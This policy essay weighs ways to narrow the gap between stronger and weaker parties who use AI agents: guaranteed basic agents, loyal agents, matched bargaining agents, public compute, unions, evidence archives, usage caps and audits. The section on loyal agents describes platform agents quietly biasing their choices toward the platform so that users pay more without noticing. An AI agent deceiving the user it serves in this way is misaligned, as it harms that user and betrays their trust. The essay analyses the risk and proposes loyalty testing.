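| A basic agent for everyone | Getting the tool | Taxpayers | Legislators, or websites that refuse agents |
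| Agents loyal to their users | Using it well | Users, perhaps with a subsidy | Online platforms |
| Matching agents of similar ability | Using it well | The marketplace and its customers | The side with the better agent |
| Public computing power | Getting the tool and using it well | Taxpayers and donors | Legislators who control the budget |
| Pooling through unions and associations | Using it well and reaching an enforcer | Members | Employers, landlords and companies |
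| Independent custody of evidence | Reaching an enforcer | Taxpayers or donors | Whoever makes the recordings |
| Stricter limits on powerful users | Narrowing the gap in use | The limited users and their regulator | The same users, by lobbying |

Pooling is the only one that can also supply the consequence, because a union can strike. The others leave that to somebody else.

### A basic agent for everyone

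The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining cost little enough. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier argues that AI agents might lower the cost enough, and he proposes guaranteeing everyone a basic agent. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea, "universal basic agency", which would entitle everyone to a useful agent, even if some people had better ones.

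One reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog objected that a world of contracts might still favour "those with better agents (i.e. the rich)". The bargaining experiments support this objection, since people with the weaker model got worse prices.

Sharp and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that a "good-enough tier" may serve for most basic uses if the benefits of better models taper off. This works for tasks where extra capability eventually stops helping, such as a benefits application. Rent negotiation has no such limit, so a basic agent can protect a tenant from an obvious mistake and still lose to the landlord's more capable one.

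The guarantee should therefore specify results, such as a form that the benefits office accepts, rather than a particular model. It would also need regular updates, because the capability needed to get those results can increase. For example, if a landlord's agent files ten motions where a lawyer once filed two, the tenant's agent has to answer ten.

At the retail price of $20 a month, subscriptions for ten million households would cost $2.4 billion a year. Sharp and colleagues warn that using a single provider could make it hard for the government to switch and could weaken competition. Using a single provider would also give the government influence over the agent citizens use to challenge its decisions. Vouchers that people could spend with any of several providers would reduce both dangers.

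Some existing schemes resemble parts of this proposal. Estonia's AI Leap programme has provided AI tools to upper-secondary schools since the 2025–26 school year, but for learning, not for disputes. In Britain, the research agency ARIA published a programme thesis by Obadia (2026) that describes agents that would act as people's "faithful representatives", negotiating for them and checking that others keep their agreements. It is a research plan and does not entitle anyone to an agent. People may also leave a free agent unused, as students in Tennessee mostly did with their AI tutor.

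### Agents that are loyal to their users

A free agent from a shopping site might serve the site's interests rather than the user's. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), want agents to act only in their users' interests. Such an agent could read a site for its user and pass on what is useful, without exposing the user to the site's tracking and advertising.

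An AI agent's disloyalty to its user can be hard to see. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) explains that an agent decides which options to consider and which supplier to use by default. Small biases in these choices add up. If each of ten steps raises the price by 1%, the user pays about 10.5% more, although no single step looks suspicious. The paper recommends running agents on the user's own device, which gives the user more control but limits the size of the model.

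Human agents, such as lawyers and brokers, already owe legal duties of loyalty, care and obedience to the people they represent, and Pattison and colleagues would build on that tradition. They propose that anyone entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an agent instead. Websites would have to disclose any restrictions on agents and justify them by citing a concrete risk, such as fraud or overloaded servers.

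Platforms have reasons to resist giving agents access, some of them fair. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate twenty times as much traffic as a person, and agents do not look at advertisements. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that much will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. In June 2026 US senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, a bill on agents' access, but as a draft it gives users no rights.

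The case for loyal agents is still mostly theoretical. Since users in the bargaining experiments could not tell that their agents were weak, they probably could not detect a disloyal one either. Independent testers would have to check for loyalty, for example by giving an agent the same shopping task with and without a commission for its maker. The landlord's agent would be loyal too, so loyal agents would remove a hidden disadvantage without making the two sides equal.

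### Matching agents of similar ability

A marketplace could require both sides to use equally capable agents. Anthropic's experiment with its employees suggests that this could help, because the price hardly changed when both sides switched to the better model.

It would be difficult for a marketplace to match buyers' and sellers' agents evenly. General ability was a poor guide to bargaining ability across companies, and a negotiation between two copies of the same model could still favour the buyer or the seller. The marketplace would need to test each agent in the role it would play. It would also have to stop companies from privately consulting a stronger model and passing its advice to the permitted one as instructions.

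The side with the better agent has little reason to join such a marketplace unless the law requires it to or most of its customers are there. A court or a public rent tribunal could impose matching more easily than a shopping site could. Even with matching, the landlord would still be better able to wait than the tenant.

### Public computing power

Public computing power would help people whose problems need more than a basic agent, such as a public defender with thousands of hours of police video to search. Britain's AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, already gives free computing time to researchers whose applications succeed, but a tenants' association is unlikely to qualify as a research group.

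There is strong evidence that more computing power produces better results, but much less that supplying it publicly narrows gaps in power. Applicants with technical staff tend to write the best applications, so a fund open to everyone could mostly help well-equipped universities and companies. Reserving a share for public defenders, auditors and associations would target the fund better.

A legislature can also fail to fund a public computing project. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but made the plan conditional on later funding. Governments could instead require companies to share their computing power, though Sharp and colleagues warn that this might divert computing power from large projects that benefit society.

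### Pooling, and the people who don't join

Ten tenants who pool their efforts can match a landlord with ten times the resources of each, but somebody has to persuade them to join. Olken's experiment shows why this is difficult. The invitations to village meetings reduced missing wages, which were owed to particular workers, but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the spending. A thinner layer of gravel harms everyone a little, so each villager can leave the complaint to someone else.

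AI agents could make organising easier. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could identify people with the same grievance and coordinate their complaints, or help them leave a service together. This would solve the problem of finding people, but not free-riding, where people leave it to others to contribute.

Sweden's Tenants' Union negotiates rents for most of the country's tenants, and many rents include a small charge that helps pay for the negotiations, whether or not the tenant is a member. An association with a steady income can keep specialist staff and fight for a precedent, as a repeat player does. But its leaders may settle for terms that suit the organisation, so members have to watch them.

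Many American companies block pooling through contracts that require customers and workers to bring claims one at a time in private arbitration. Lawyers responded by filing thousands of individual claims together. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, at a cost of millions of dollars in fees. By then, DoorDash had tried to move its couriers to another arbitration service with different rules for mass claims. AI makes such filings cheaper to prepare, but companies still write the contracts that set the terms of arbitration.

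### Keeping evidence out of the other side's hands

A third party could hold records that both sides may need. A body-worn camera, for example, could send its footage to an archive outside the police department. The archive would calculate a digital fingerprint of each file, which would no longer match if anyone edited the file, and would release the footage to either side under the same rules.

The International Bar Association's eyeWitness to Atrocities app, launched in 2015, does something similar for people who film war crimes. It records when and where they took a picture and stores a copy on a secure server. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia leaders in a trial that used pictures from the app. This shows that a court will accept such evidence, though one case doesn't show how often this works.

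Olken's experiment offers indirect support. Some villagers received anonymous comment forms about the road project. The forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed all of them, which kept village officials from steering the forms to their supporters. Olken concludes that citizen monitoring needs protection from local elites.

An independent archive can't store what nobody recorded. It would also hold intimate video of many people who had done nothing wrong, and a government might demand access to identify protesters. The main political obstacle is that an agency that benefits from holding the evidence would have to agree to give it up or lose in court, as the federal government's refusal to share evidence about the Minneapolis shootings shows.

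### Stricter limits on powerful users

All the proposals so far try to strengthen the weaker party. A government could also hold back the stronger one, for instance by limiting how many automated eviction cases a company may file each month, or by charging more for each extra case, as Schneier and Sanders suggest. These rules would depend on the user's size, so access would no longer be symmetric.

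The closest evidence comes from limits on election spending. *Money and Politics* (Avis et al., 2022) studied spending limits in Brazilian mayoral campaigns and found that stricter limits attracted a larger and less wealthy pool of candidates and made incumbents less likely to be reelected. Schools and health services did not measurably improve in the short run. Limiting the stronger side can therefore make a contest more open without producing better decisions.

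Campaign spending is easier to count than AI use. A landlord could divide its flats among twenty companies or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody would see how much it used. Limits on what the landlord does with AI, such as filing cases, are easier to enforce than limits on how much AI it uses. Sharp and colleagues also warn that caps on agents' power could hold back innovation, which is another reason to limit filings instead. The biggest difficulty is that governments are among the most powerful users and would write their own limits.

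### Paying someone to act

The audits in Indonesia and Brazil suggest spending public money instead on an enforcer who looks for wrongdoing without waiting for a complaint. Suppose a landlord company wrongly keeps 500 deposits of $1,000. If five tenants use AI to sue and win, the company repays $5,000 and keeps $495,000. If a regulator audits one landlord in ten each year and makes the guilty ones repay everything, the company loses $50,000 on average, ten times as much, but still profits from withholding deposits. To remove the profit, the regulator would have to charge ten times what the landlord kept or audit more often.

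Real officials may respond to smaller risks than this arithmetic implies. A Brazilian municipality had about a 1.3% chance of being selected for an audit in any one lottery, and between 9% and 26% over a mayor's term, yet audits reduced corruption. AI could help a regulator examine more landlords with the same staff, and tenants' complaints could help the regulator decide where to look. In Rio, too, the largest change came when researchers gave cameras to the supervisors of the officers they were studying.

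Auditors can become too friendly with the people they inspect or take bribes from them. Choosing targets by public lottery helps, because a minister cannot quietly spare an ally. But a government can still cut the audit agency's budget or ignore its reports. The Brazilian agency inspected mayors on behalf of a more powerful federal government. An agency that audits the national government has no such backing, so it depends on courts, legislators or voters to act on its findings.
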